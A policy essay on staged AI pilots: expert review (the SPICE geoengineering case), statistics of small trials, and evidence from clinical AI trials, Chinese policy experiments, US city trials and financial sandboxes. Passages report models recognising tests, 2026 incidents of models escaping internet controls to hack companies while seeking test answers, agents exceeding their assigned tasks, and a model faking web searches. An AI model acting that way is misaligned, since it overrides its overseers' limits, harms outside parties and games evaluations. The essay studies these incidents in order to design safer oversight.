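The fullest example of review and public engagement around one test is Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a climate research project funded by Britain's public research councils in 2010. Its scientists were studying whether a giant balloon could hold up a 20-kilometre pipe that sprayed reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. They wanted to try a one-kilometre version first, pumping about 150 litres of water over a deserted field to see how the pipe and balloon moved in the wind.

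The test posed almost no physical danger, but it would have moved research on reflecting sunlight out of the laboratory. The councils therefore withheld its funding until the team had passed a "stage gate", a panel's review against five criteria. National Academies slides list the panel's members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. The panel could only advise the councils, which made the decision (Fondazione Bassetti, 2013).

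The panel met in June 2011. The table combines the panel's requests with the criteria in Stelzer (2020), *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering*.

| Criterion | Panel's response |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Met |
| The test complies with regulations | Met |
| The team will explain the project's nature and purpose to everyone concerned | Revise the communications plan |
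| The team has described future uses and effects and will keep them under review | Do more on risks, ethics and social effects, and keep updating it |
| The team has ways to understand the views of the public and stakeholders | Public dialogue sufficient; consult interest groups as well |

The public dialogue took place before the panel met. For *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) recruited 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham without telling them that the subject was geoengineering. The groups spent a day and a half learning about the options, drawing up questions and putting them to a SPICE engineer. Almost all were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with the technology it was meant to advance. They asked who would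 control the technology, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much a one-kilometre test could reveal about a 20-kilometre pipe.

These views changed what the panel asked for. It told the team to use the findings when planning how to inform people near the site. Because participants had asked what would come next, it also told the team to keep assessing the wider risks. The balloon and pipe stayed the same. The scientists had designed the test before the dialogue began, so participants could attach conditions but had little chance to propose a different experiment.

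In September 2011 the team announced at a science festival when and where the test would take place. The funders postponed it the same month on the panel's recommendation, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Time for a Government Advisory Committee on Geoengineering Research*. More than 50 campaign groups signed a petition to cancel it. Critics argued that even a harmless test would distract from cutting emissions. Then most of the team learned that one of its scientists was named on a patent application for similar technology, filed before the project existed.

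The team cancelled the test in May 2012, and its members gave different reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). Matt Watson, the lead scientist, mentioned the lack of international rules, the patent application and the time needed to discuss both. The project was nearing its end, so postponing the test again would have amounted to cancelling it. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, stressed that the funder had never approved the test and that the team was tired of waiting. Pidgeon and colleagues attributed the cancellation mainly to the patent application.

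These accounts are compatible. The reviewers could delay the test because the funder controlled the money and followed their advice, but they never rejected it. The delay, the patent and the approaching end of the project led the scientists to give up. Several members of the public had said, without being prompted, that they were suspicious of commercial interests, although the patent itself hardly came up. The dialogue therefore brought out a type of problem that the experts' five criteria did not cover.

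Stelzer, however, thinks SPICE shows how participation can set research back, since stakeholders may disagree about what the problem is and the more powerful ones can dominate. He would give more of the ethical assessment to experts. But the 32 members of the public would have allowed the test, and the campaigners would probably have opposed it without any formal engagement. The case better supports a criticism of the timing. Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, and Richard Owen, who designed the process, concluded that the framework should have existed before the project, and that nobody should have announced a date until the team had met the criteria. Watson largely agreed in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011), but added that the team had needed clearer warning of the gate.

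### Is review too slow, or only for show?

Delay ended SPICE's field test, and AI developers have less time to spare. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which an OpenAI model drafted and the scholar Andrew Maynard edited, objects that consultation takes time and openness, which companies or countries racing to build stronger systems may not allow. If reviewers needed eight months to approve the tenants' agent, the supplier might have replaced the underlying model before they finished.

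Stanford avoided much of the delay by fitting its review into the existing grant timetable. Bernstein told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that he had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised to get so few. Reviewers of an AI pilot can also approve its permitted tasks, safeguards and stopping conditions, and agree in advance which changes to the model require another review. That would let routine updates proceed while limiting *scope creep*, in which a pilot's uses, users or system expand beyond what reviewers examined. A developer determined to release a product next week would still have to accept some delay.

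The opposite worry is that review changes only the paperwork. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, observe that some researchers treat ethics approval as a box to tick. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed papers that reviewers at a leading AI conference had flagged for ethical concerns. They compared 446 rejected or withdrawn papers with the versions that appeared later. In 217 cases they saw no change related to the concern, and in another 153 the researchers had mainly reworded the text. The researchers had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing identifying details or adding a safety test.

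Researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after being rejected. Nishi and colleagues may underestimate the effect of review because they could not count projects abandoned after being flagged. They also studied finished research, which is harder to change. Stanford's panel saw proposals before the work began and before researchers received their funding, which probably helps explain why it obtained firmer commitments.

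Dawson and colleagues recommend a review after the research as well as before it. Nishi and colleagues want ethical scrutiny before data collection, and a rule that researchers must disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. A pilot can combine these ideas between stages. Before the city extended the agent from 200 tenants to 3,000, it would have to tell the reviewers how it had addressed each of their concerns, and the council would withhold the next stage's money until the reviewers had replied.

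## What can a pilot of broadly capable AI measure?

The city's reviewers need usable evidence from the first stage to decide whether to extend the tenants' agent. Such evidence is scarce even in health care, where trials are routine. In Hughes's interview *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI says the lack of proof that the tools work is a bigger obstacle than policy. A pilot with a few thousand users can measure costs, common errors and changes in people's work fairly well. It provides much less evidence about rare disasters or what happens once everyone uses the system.

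### Measures and the comparisons they need

The simplest design is monitoring, in which staff record what the system does and what happens afterwards, with no comparison group. The city could learn how often the agent quotes a wrong deadline, but not whether housing officers working alone would make that mistake more often.

A before-and-after comparison adds figures from the period before the pilot. It misleads if something else changed at the same time. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, added automatic reminders to its medical records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But Penda was also making other efforts to improve quality then, so nobody can tell how much of the rise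 came from the reminders.

Randomisation solves this problem. The organisers draw lots to decide which people or offices use the system, so the groups differ only by chance and experience the same events. If the city wants every office to have the agent eventually, it can use a stepped rollout, in which offices start in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

| Measure | How to collect it | Design |
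|---|---|---|
| Errors and incidents | Experts check a random sample of outputs; staff report incidents | Monitoring gives the rate; a randomised or stepped rollout shows whether the system reduces errors |
| Human overrides | Logs show whether staff followed, changed or rejected the advice | Monitoring, with experts judging whether staff were right |
| Misuse attempts | Reviewers or automated graders search the logs for forbidden requests | Monitoring, plus testers who attack the system on purpose |
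| Effects on work and users | Time per case, quality of decisions, what happens to clients | Randomised or stepped rollout |
| Differences between groups | The same measures, split by language, age or disability | The same design as for the measure itself, with enough people in each group |
| Complaints | Complaints and appeals, plus interviews with a random sample of users | Before-and-after comparison if the complaints procedure stays the same; otherwise randomised |
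| Cost | Fees, staff time, the cost of correcting errors | Monitoring for spending; randomised or stepped rollout for savings |

Surveys of willing users are a weak substitute for these measures. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, describe a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic. Twenty clinicians answered the survey at the start and 17 at the end, and the response rate fell from 71% to 49%. The score for willingness to recommend the tool dropped from +20 to about +12, but with so few answers, a couple of people could account for the whole change. Clinicians who had lost interest may also have ignored the second survey, in which case the true drop was larger.

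### A randomised trial in Kenya

Penda later replaced its reminders with AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool between April and July 2025 with 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the tool could also apply it to patients seen without the tool.

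The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after three and fourteen days. A panel of physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the raw difference, probably because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, one clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it.

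The officers' written work did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system, and spending on antibiotics fell by about fifteen cents. Korom and colleagues, who included OpenAI staff, had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of 39,849 visits at Penda. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, but the share of patients who said they were not feeling better was not significantly different (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it). Neither study established that the tool helps patients, but a regulator who saw only the error rates would conclude that it does.

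Overrides were harder to interpret. The panel rated the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of it safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their decision justified in just 284. Without this review, the overrides would have looked like careful supervision of the tool, when officers were often rejecting good advice.

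Clinicians using an earlier version of AI Consult also followed potentially harmful advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had asked the tool for advice. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians had adopted at least part of it in 67 of those (58%). Clinicians had acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. A pilot therefore has to measure how well leaving the final decision to a human works as a safeguard.

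In the same review, harmful advice was about as common for patients aged 40 to 59 (15 of 150) as for those aged 18 to 39 (56 of 730), but clinicians adopted it in 13 of the 15 cases in the older group and only 25 of the 56 in the younger one. The numbers are small and the researchers made many comparisons, so the difference in adoption could be due to chance. If it is real, it lies in how clinicians responded, which a laboratory test of the model would not have revealed.

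Even this trial measured only one use of a general-purpose model. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which main outcome to choose for such a technology, because a measure specific to one disease misses most of what the tool does, while deaths and hospital admissions are too rare to use instead. The same problem applies to the tenants' agent. Counting evictions would miss its effect on repairs, and an overall satisfaction score could hide a serious fault in its payment plans. The city could choose an outcome for each task in advance, but it would then have fewer cases for each one.

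### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent handles 250 cases, the threshold that Utah uses in one of its AI pilots, and causes no serious harm. To see how much this proves, let *p* be the true probability of harm in each case. If the cases are independent, the probability that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

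(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug safety specialists call this the "rule of three", and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Cases without serious harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
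| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

So 250 cases without a serious harm do not show that the agent is safe. If the city went on to use it for 20,000 cases a year, that result would be compatible with up to 240 serious harms a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot is too small to show that. A single serious harm among the 250 cases would raise the upper bound on the rate from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

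The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the bounds there are much weaker. If 50 of the 250 tenants write poor English and no harm is recorded among them, their harm rate could still be as high as 6%. In the Kenyan review of 2024 visits, the physicians found no harmful advice for patients aged 60 or over, but there were only 14 of them. An exact calculation, which is better for such a small group, gives an upper bound of about 19%.

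The arithmetic holds only if someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, in how many people and for how long. For example, Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases soon after the first version of AI Consult launched. One lacked enough documentation to assess, and the team found nothing unsafe in the other 99. The rule of three would put the harm rate below about 3%, yet the later review of the same version found 7.8%.

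The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because if 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, the probability of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. The later panel counted minor concerns and rated only 2.5% of cases as major. At that rate, an audit of 99 cases would find no major concerns about 8% of the time, so the two results are compatible for major harms. The later figures are also uncertain, because one evaluator supplied 10 of the 37 major concerns and a further check found that many were matters of judgement. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice. A pilot plan should therefore define "serious harm" and choose outside reviewers before anyone sees the results.

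### Why 2,000 patients may count as 336

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but people in the same clinic share staff, equipment and habits, so their results resemble one another. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a clinic were identical and measuring a second one would add no information.

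Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the sample a trial needs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of people in each cluster, and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical values of *r* between 0.01 and 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites.

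In a pilot with 20 clinics, 100 patients per clinic and *r* = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 2,000 patients provide as much information as about 336 independent ones (2,000 / 5.95). If no patient suffered serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be roughly 0.9% instead of 0.15%.

Adding patients in the same clinics soon stops helping. With 20 clinics and *r* = 0.05, the effective number cannot exceed 20 / 0.05 = 400, however many patients each clinic treats. Spreading the same 2,000 patients over 100 clinics, 20 in each, reduces the design effect to 1.95 and raises the effective number to about 1,026. A city would therefore get more reliable results by trying the agent with a few tenants in each of many offices, although one large office would be easier to supervise.

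The organisers have to estimate *r* before the trial. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies an *r* below 0.01. They planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If *r* had been 0.05, those 9,000 patients would have provided only as much information as about 1,650 independent patients.

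AI adds a form of clustering that the formula leaves out. Every office in the pilot uses the same model, so if the model misreads a certain date format, it will do so in every office on the same day. A pilot in twenty offices therefore has only one sample of the model, even though it has twenty samples of how people work.

### What a small pilot misses

Rare catastrophes are the clearest example of what a pilot can miss. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that finding modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Detecting rare failures in widely used AI systems would take much larger trials. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A trial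 of a million conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of including such a failure, while a service that handled a billion would produce about a hundred.

Other effects appear only when most people use a system. Suppose the agent gets repairs done a week sooner for the first 200 tenants because it writes to landlords more persistently than people do. If the town has the same number of plumbers as before, those tenants have only moved up the queue, and the gain disappears once all tenants have the agent. A randomised trial would exaggerate the benefit further, because it would compare the 200 with tenants whom they had pushed down the queue. One of the main weaknesses of pilots that Weidinger and colleagues list is that wide adoption can cancel an effect that was real on a small scale. Harms can also grow with scale, for example if landlords respond to thousands of automatic complaints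 by ignoring all of them.

Weidinger and colleagues also warn that results from one setting may not hold in another. Penda is a private urban network with good digital records and regular clinical audits, and Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards. But clinics without reliable connections or laboratories might not be able to act on its advice. If organisers choose unusually capable places for a pilot, as officials have done in Chinese policy experiments, they introduce site selection bias.

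Determined attackers don't behave like a random sample of users, because they search for the one request that works and then repeat it. A pilot with 200 tenants offers them little to steal, so an absence of attacks mostly shows that nobody thought the pilot worth attacking. Weidinger and colleagues observe that people typically discover new ways to make models fail after public release, even when specialists have tried to break the models beforehand.

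Users also find purposes nobody planned. In the Mayo Clinic pilot, clinicians at first used the model mainly for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks, but within two months had shifted towards documentation, summaries and research. An evaluation designed around the early uses would have missed much of what they were doing by the end. Organisers can detect such changes if the pilot permits a wide enough range of tasks and they read a sample of the logs throughout.

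The model may change before the results arrive. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and published in June 2026, by which time OpenAI had deployed at least four models in its GPT-5 series. They call their results a benchmark for that moment, not a fixed estimate. Behaviour can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may account for some of this. The city could require the supplier to keep one version for the whole stage. If a security fault forces an update, the organisers should record the date, repeat the main tests and stop treating the earlier clean cases as full evidence about the new version.

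### Models that recognise a test

Models can recognise laboratory tests, a problem that a pilot partly avoids. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with only 5.4% of the records from real conversations. Exam-style questions and standard file names often revealed that a record came from a test.

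Real tenants' problems give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. But a pilot can add its own clues, for instance if the city's instructions tell the agent that it is taking part in a trial, or if officers keep submitting invented cases to check on it. The organisers should give the agent the instructions and tools they intend to use later, and compare its behaviour in the pilot with its behaviour after wider release.

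### Do the limits hold?

Weidinger and colleagues note that a realistic pilot is itself a deployment and carries some of the same risks. Organisers accept those risks because they expect the limits on users, tasks and access to contain any damage. Several incidents in 2026 showed that organisers need to check whether those limits will work.

In July, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they then broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. The models were looking for the test answers, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which its models had attacked real companies. An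 outside contractor's test environments had been open to the internet by mistake, and nobody had noticed since the earliest case in April. One model had attacked a company because it had the same name as the fictional target in the test.

Agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the institute had allowed internet access and switched off filters that block malicious behaviour. The agents had therefore not escaped, but they did go beyond their assigned task.

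The incidents show that a boundary can fail because a model defeats it, someone configures it wrongly, or it never covered the action. They do not indicate how often a housing agent would exceed its permissions, because all three organisations were testing hacking skills, and both OpenAI and AISI had weakened the usual safeguards. Ordinary pilots have configuration errors too. One in the Kenyan trial briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult, and the researchers recorded 45 violations as a result.

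The city should therefore test the agent's limits before admitting tenants and keep measuring them afterwards. It could try to make the agent contact someone outside the permitted list, and log outgoing messages where the agent cannot alter the record. AISI's security staff discovered an incident there through unusual data transfers and contained it within about an hour. If nobody monitors the agent's limits, a report of no incidents may only mean that none have been detected.

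### Combining pilots with other evidence

These gaps would be a decisive objection to pilots if a pilot had to prove safety by itself, but defenders can reply that laboratory testers handle the dangerous cases and monitoring after release catches the rare ones. Testers can ask a model for help with a poison, or attack it thousands of times, without involving tenants. After release, a national service might handle in a day the 30,000 cases that a city pilot would need years to collect.

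Researchers are also finding ways to predict faults before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, then use the highest probabilities to predict what will happen with up to a thousand times as many requests. Williams and colleagues have an unreleased model write the next reply in past conversations stripped of identifying details. Their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while only using the browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. Both methods could help a city decide which faults to look for, but neither can show how a tenant or landlord would react to an answer.

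The reply holds only if someone keeps monitoring the system after the pilot ends. In their review of Penda's records, Agweyu and colleagues call for the kind of surveillance used for new medicines, because companies often update their models and performance can drift. They doubt that developers and health services will accept the extra work unless a regulator requires it.

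## How often do governments act on what pilots find?

Even a pilot with sound measurements and secure limits changes a rule only if someone in government acts on the results. In studies covering hundreds of pilots, Chinese ministries extended about half of the policies they tested to the whole country, and American cities kept about a quarter of the changes they tried. These figures measure adoption, which is easier to observe than influence. A government may adopt a policy it had already chosen, or drop a good one because nobody has time to run it, and in either case it has learned little from the pilot.

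### China's 633 policy experiments

Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried many policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 official documents to trace 633 of these experiments, which 98 ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. Subjects included carbon trading, business licences and crop insurance. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years and expanded in about two rounds, so many resembled staged pilots.

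The government extended 53.9% of these policies nationwide, but not every roll-out depended on results. In 30.7% of the experiments, it had set a national timetable before the trial began. It extended 62% of those policies, compared with 36.2% of the rest. (The weighted average of these two rates is about 44%, below the overall 53.9%, probably because they include some 104 unfinished experiments that the overall figure leaves out.) When a trial disappointed, ministries usually stopped expanding it, and they explicitly cancelled very few trials.

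The commission that coordinates China's reforms says that test sites should be "fairly representative". To check whether they were, Wang and Yang compared income per head in each experiment's test sites with that in places that did not take part, using figures from the year before the trial. Where provinces had picked the counties, Wang and Yang compared counties only within the same province. The test sites were richer on average in 80.7% of the experiments, while unbiased selection would give about half. The gap was statistically significant at the 10% level in 50.5% of the experiments, while chance alone would produce such a gap in about 10% of them.

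Local leaders and ministers both had reasons to favour certain places. Politicians who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to be promoted. When a minister who had once worked in a province took over a ministry, that ministry assigned the province 28.8% more experiments. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias in site selection to incentives like these. Sites were closer to representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments volunteered.

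Local leaders also made a special effort during the trial. Test counties increased their spending in the relevant policy area by about 5%, and by more if their leaders had good prospects of promotion. When the same policies went national, counties that had not been test sites made no such increase.

The central government could have allowed for all this by discounting good results from rich and unusually well-funded places. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at chance events unrelated to the policy, and found that it partly mistook the effects of local money and ambition for those of the policy. For example, some counties earned unexpected money from converting farmland for development because their terrain suited building and national interest rates had moved in their favour. If a test county's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points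 more likely to go national. If a change of local leader raised career incentives by one standard deviation, the chance rose by 7.1 points.

The same two results are also fairly strong evidence that pilots influence governments. If ministries had ignored what happened at the test sites, a windfall in one county should not have affected a national decision. On the four-step scale, the trials affected whether some policies existed at all, though partly for the wrong reasons.

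On average, a policy's effect on local growth fell by 74% once it was rolled out beyond its test sites. One long experiment gave more than 1,100 counties greater control over their finances. Richer counties dominated the early rounds and gained from the change, while poorer ones did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationally. In this case the government brought poorer counties into later rounds, and it never extended the reform to the whole country. If it had stopped testing after the first two years, it would have seen mainly the gains.

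Wang and Yang (2025), in the journal version of the paper, reach the same main conclusions about site selection, local effort and the government's failure to allow for them. However, they study only experiments that the central government had already endorsed, judge very different policies by economic growth, and do not establish whether China would have done better or worse without experiments.

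The Chinese evidence also applies only partly to AI. A Chinese experiment tested the policy itself, so a ministry could act on a good result by extending that policy. A regulator cannot do this with the results of an AI pilot. The 53.9% is therefore weak evidence of how often AI pilots would change rules, and the 74% should not be applied to error rates. The bias in choosing sites is more likely to recur in AI pilots. A city that volunteers for one probably has better records and keener staff than a city that doesn't, and a supplier hoping for a national contract has a strong incentive to send its best engineers.

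### 73 trials in American cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studies a setting where governments should have found it easy to act on results. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials of changes to letters, emails and other messages. They worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services. In one trial, a city sent people with unpaid traffic fines either the usual letter or a simpler version, and counted how many paid within three months. City staff helped design the messages and dealt with legal and political objections in advance. DellaVigna and colleagues later asked every department involved which messages it was now sending.

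Cities had adopted a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The table shows how the rate varied.

| What differed between trials | Share of trials after which the city adopted the message |
|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 25% without a statistically significant benefit; 30% with one |
| Size of the effect | 17% in the lowest third; 38% in the highest third |
| Size of the city | 22% in smaller cities; 32% in larger ones |
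| Staff who had worked on the trial | 19% if they had all left; 33% if at least one remained |
| Existing process | 12% if the message was new; 67% if the city already sent a version of it |

Only the last difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. A city that already sent a yearly tax notice had staff, a budget and a date for the next one, so it only had to change the wording. Cities that had invented a reminder for the trial needed to set up a new routine, and most sent nothing afterwards. The gap was about as wide for online messages, so the price of paper and postage doesn't explain it. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so differences between cities don't explain it either. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, most of them researchers, to predict the gap. Their average prediction was 11 percentage points, and the actual gap was 55.

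Where a routine existed, officials responded to the results, adopting nine of the ten messages that had produced a significant benefit and five of the eleven that had not. The numbers are small, but they suggest that evidence has more influence when acting on it takes little extra work. City officials gave a similar account when DellaVigna and colleagues asked what would help them adopt a successful message. They ranked priority from their leaders first and rated stronger evidence and reminders least useful.

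The cities missed much of the possible improvement by not adopting messages that worked. Across all 73 trials, counting no gain where a city adopted nothing, targeted outcomes such as bill payment improved by an estimated average of 0.89 percentage points. The average would have been 2.70 points if the cities had adopted every message with a positive effect.

The 27% leaves out indirect influence, such as the British Earnings Top-Up pilot's influence on later benefits. After 22% of the trials, officials mentioned that the city had used similar ideas in other messages or later run its own trials. This was more common when the original trial had produced a significant benefit. The 22% is only a rough guide, because it relies on what officials happened to mention.

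Adoption is also low for projects other than city letters. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study that found that 24% of 41 innovations funded by the American aid agency USAID eventually reached more than a million people. Innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, although they may also have been cheaper.

Acting on a trial's results is much easier for letters than for AI regulation. One department can change a letter, few people will lobby against the change, and the trial tests the exact text the city would send. AI rules usually need several bodies to agree, while companies with money at stake argue over the wording. If cities did not use 70% of the messages that had clearly worked, it would be optimistic to expect AI regulators to do better just because a pilot was rigorous.

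The finding about routines probably applies to AI pilots better than the 27% figure does. A regulator that revises its guidance every two years is much like a city that sends a yearly notice, because someone is already due to rewrite the text. A pilot whose findings call for an entirely new law is closer to the 52 trials of new messages, most of which did not lead to adoption.

### Brazilian mayors who used research

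Politicians can be quite willing to act on research when someone brings it to them. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment at a 2016 convention for recently elected and re-elected mayors in Brazil. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter explained how the letters work, showed an example and described the results of several trials, including one in Peru where simple reminders had increased tax compliance by 10%.

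Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they sent reminders to taxpayers. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited to the session, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation itself raised adoption by roughly four points.

In a separate experiment on how officials treat evidence, Hjort and colleagues gave 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, lottery tickets and let them trade some for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them and gave more weight to larger studies, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

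These experiments are good evidence that politicians do not simply ignore research, but they do not isolate the effect of the findings. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have acted because they had just learned that such letters existed, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The policy was also cheap, politically safe and already backed by several trials.

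The Brazilian and American results are compatible, since officials in both countries acted more readily when acting took little work. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had more effect on the wording of letters in municipalities that already sent them, although a different model fitted the data about as well.

The mayors could adopt the letters on their own authority, and several trials had produced similar results. A rule-maker dealing with AI would rarely be in that position. A minister with one pilot report on an AI housing assistant, for example, has weaker evidence and needs more people's agreement.

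### Financial sandboxes

Financial sandboxes look like a closer match for AI, because a regulator supervises them and the products are new technologies. Ahern credits the idea to Mark Walport, Britain's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced its sandbox in November 2015 and admitted the first firms a year later. More than fifty countries have since introduced one, and the EU borrowed the idea for its AI Act.

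*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the British scheme works. Firms apply to join a six-month round. The FCA looks for a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, a need for the regulator's help, and a test plan with safeguards for customers. It assigns each successful applicant a case officer, who helps design the test and complete the paperwork. The firm then offers its product to a limited set of customers under a restricted authorisation and reports regularly to the FCA. It submits a final report at the end, and many firms then apply for permanent authorisation. By April 2019, the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five rounds.

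The scheme therefore includes three parts of a staged pilot: admission, limited use and a report that goes straight to a regulator. It was reasonable to hope the scheme would improve the rules as well as the products.

Researchers have mostly measured outcomes other than whether governments act on what pilots find. Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later round. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or $700,000, and its probability of raising any capital by 50%. A comparison with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result. In the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) also report that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and did better on patenting.

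The FCA did not choose firms at random, so some of the effect may come from its picking promising ones. The comparison with later entrants reduces this problem, because the FCA eventually picked those firms too. Firms whose chief executives had a background in law gained less from entry, which suggests that the regulator's advice accounted for part of the benefit.

The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, when most firms would still have been running their six-month tests, and was no longer statistically significant a year after entry. Investors seem to have reacted to the FCA's decision to admit the firm, which Cornelli and colleagues liken to a certificate of quality, before anyone knew the test results. A sandbox could therefore increase firms' funding even if the regulator learned nothing from it.

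Ahern finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. In the results she cites, investment tends to rise, and policymakers report mixed effects on competition. She also notes that sandboxes take up a lot of a regulator's time and help only the few firms admitted. Cornelli and colleagues point out that regulators can use what they learn to adapt their rules quickly, and Ahern notes that they may discover the need for a new legal framework. Funding figures and survival rates don't measure whether a regulator gained either benefit.

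With more than fifty countries involved, some sandboxes have very probably led to rule changes. But working out how often this happens would also require a count of the sandboxes that changed nothing, and the OECD's account of Korea's difficulties is a reason not to assume that it happens often. Sandboxes may also influence regulators without changing the rules, because a regulator can use what it learned from one firm when deciding how to treat the next.

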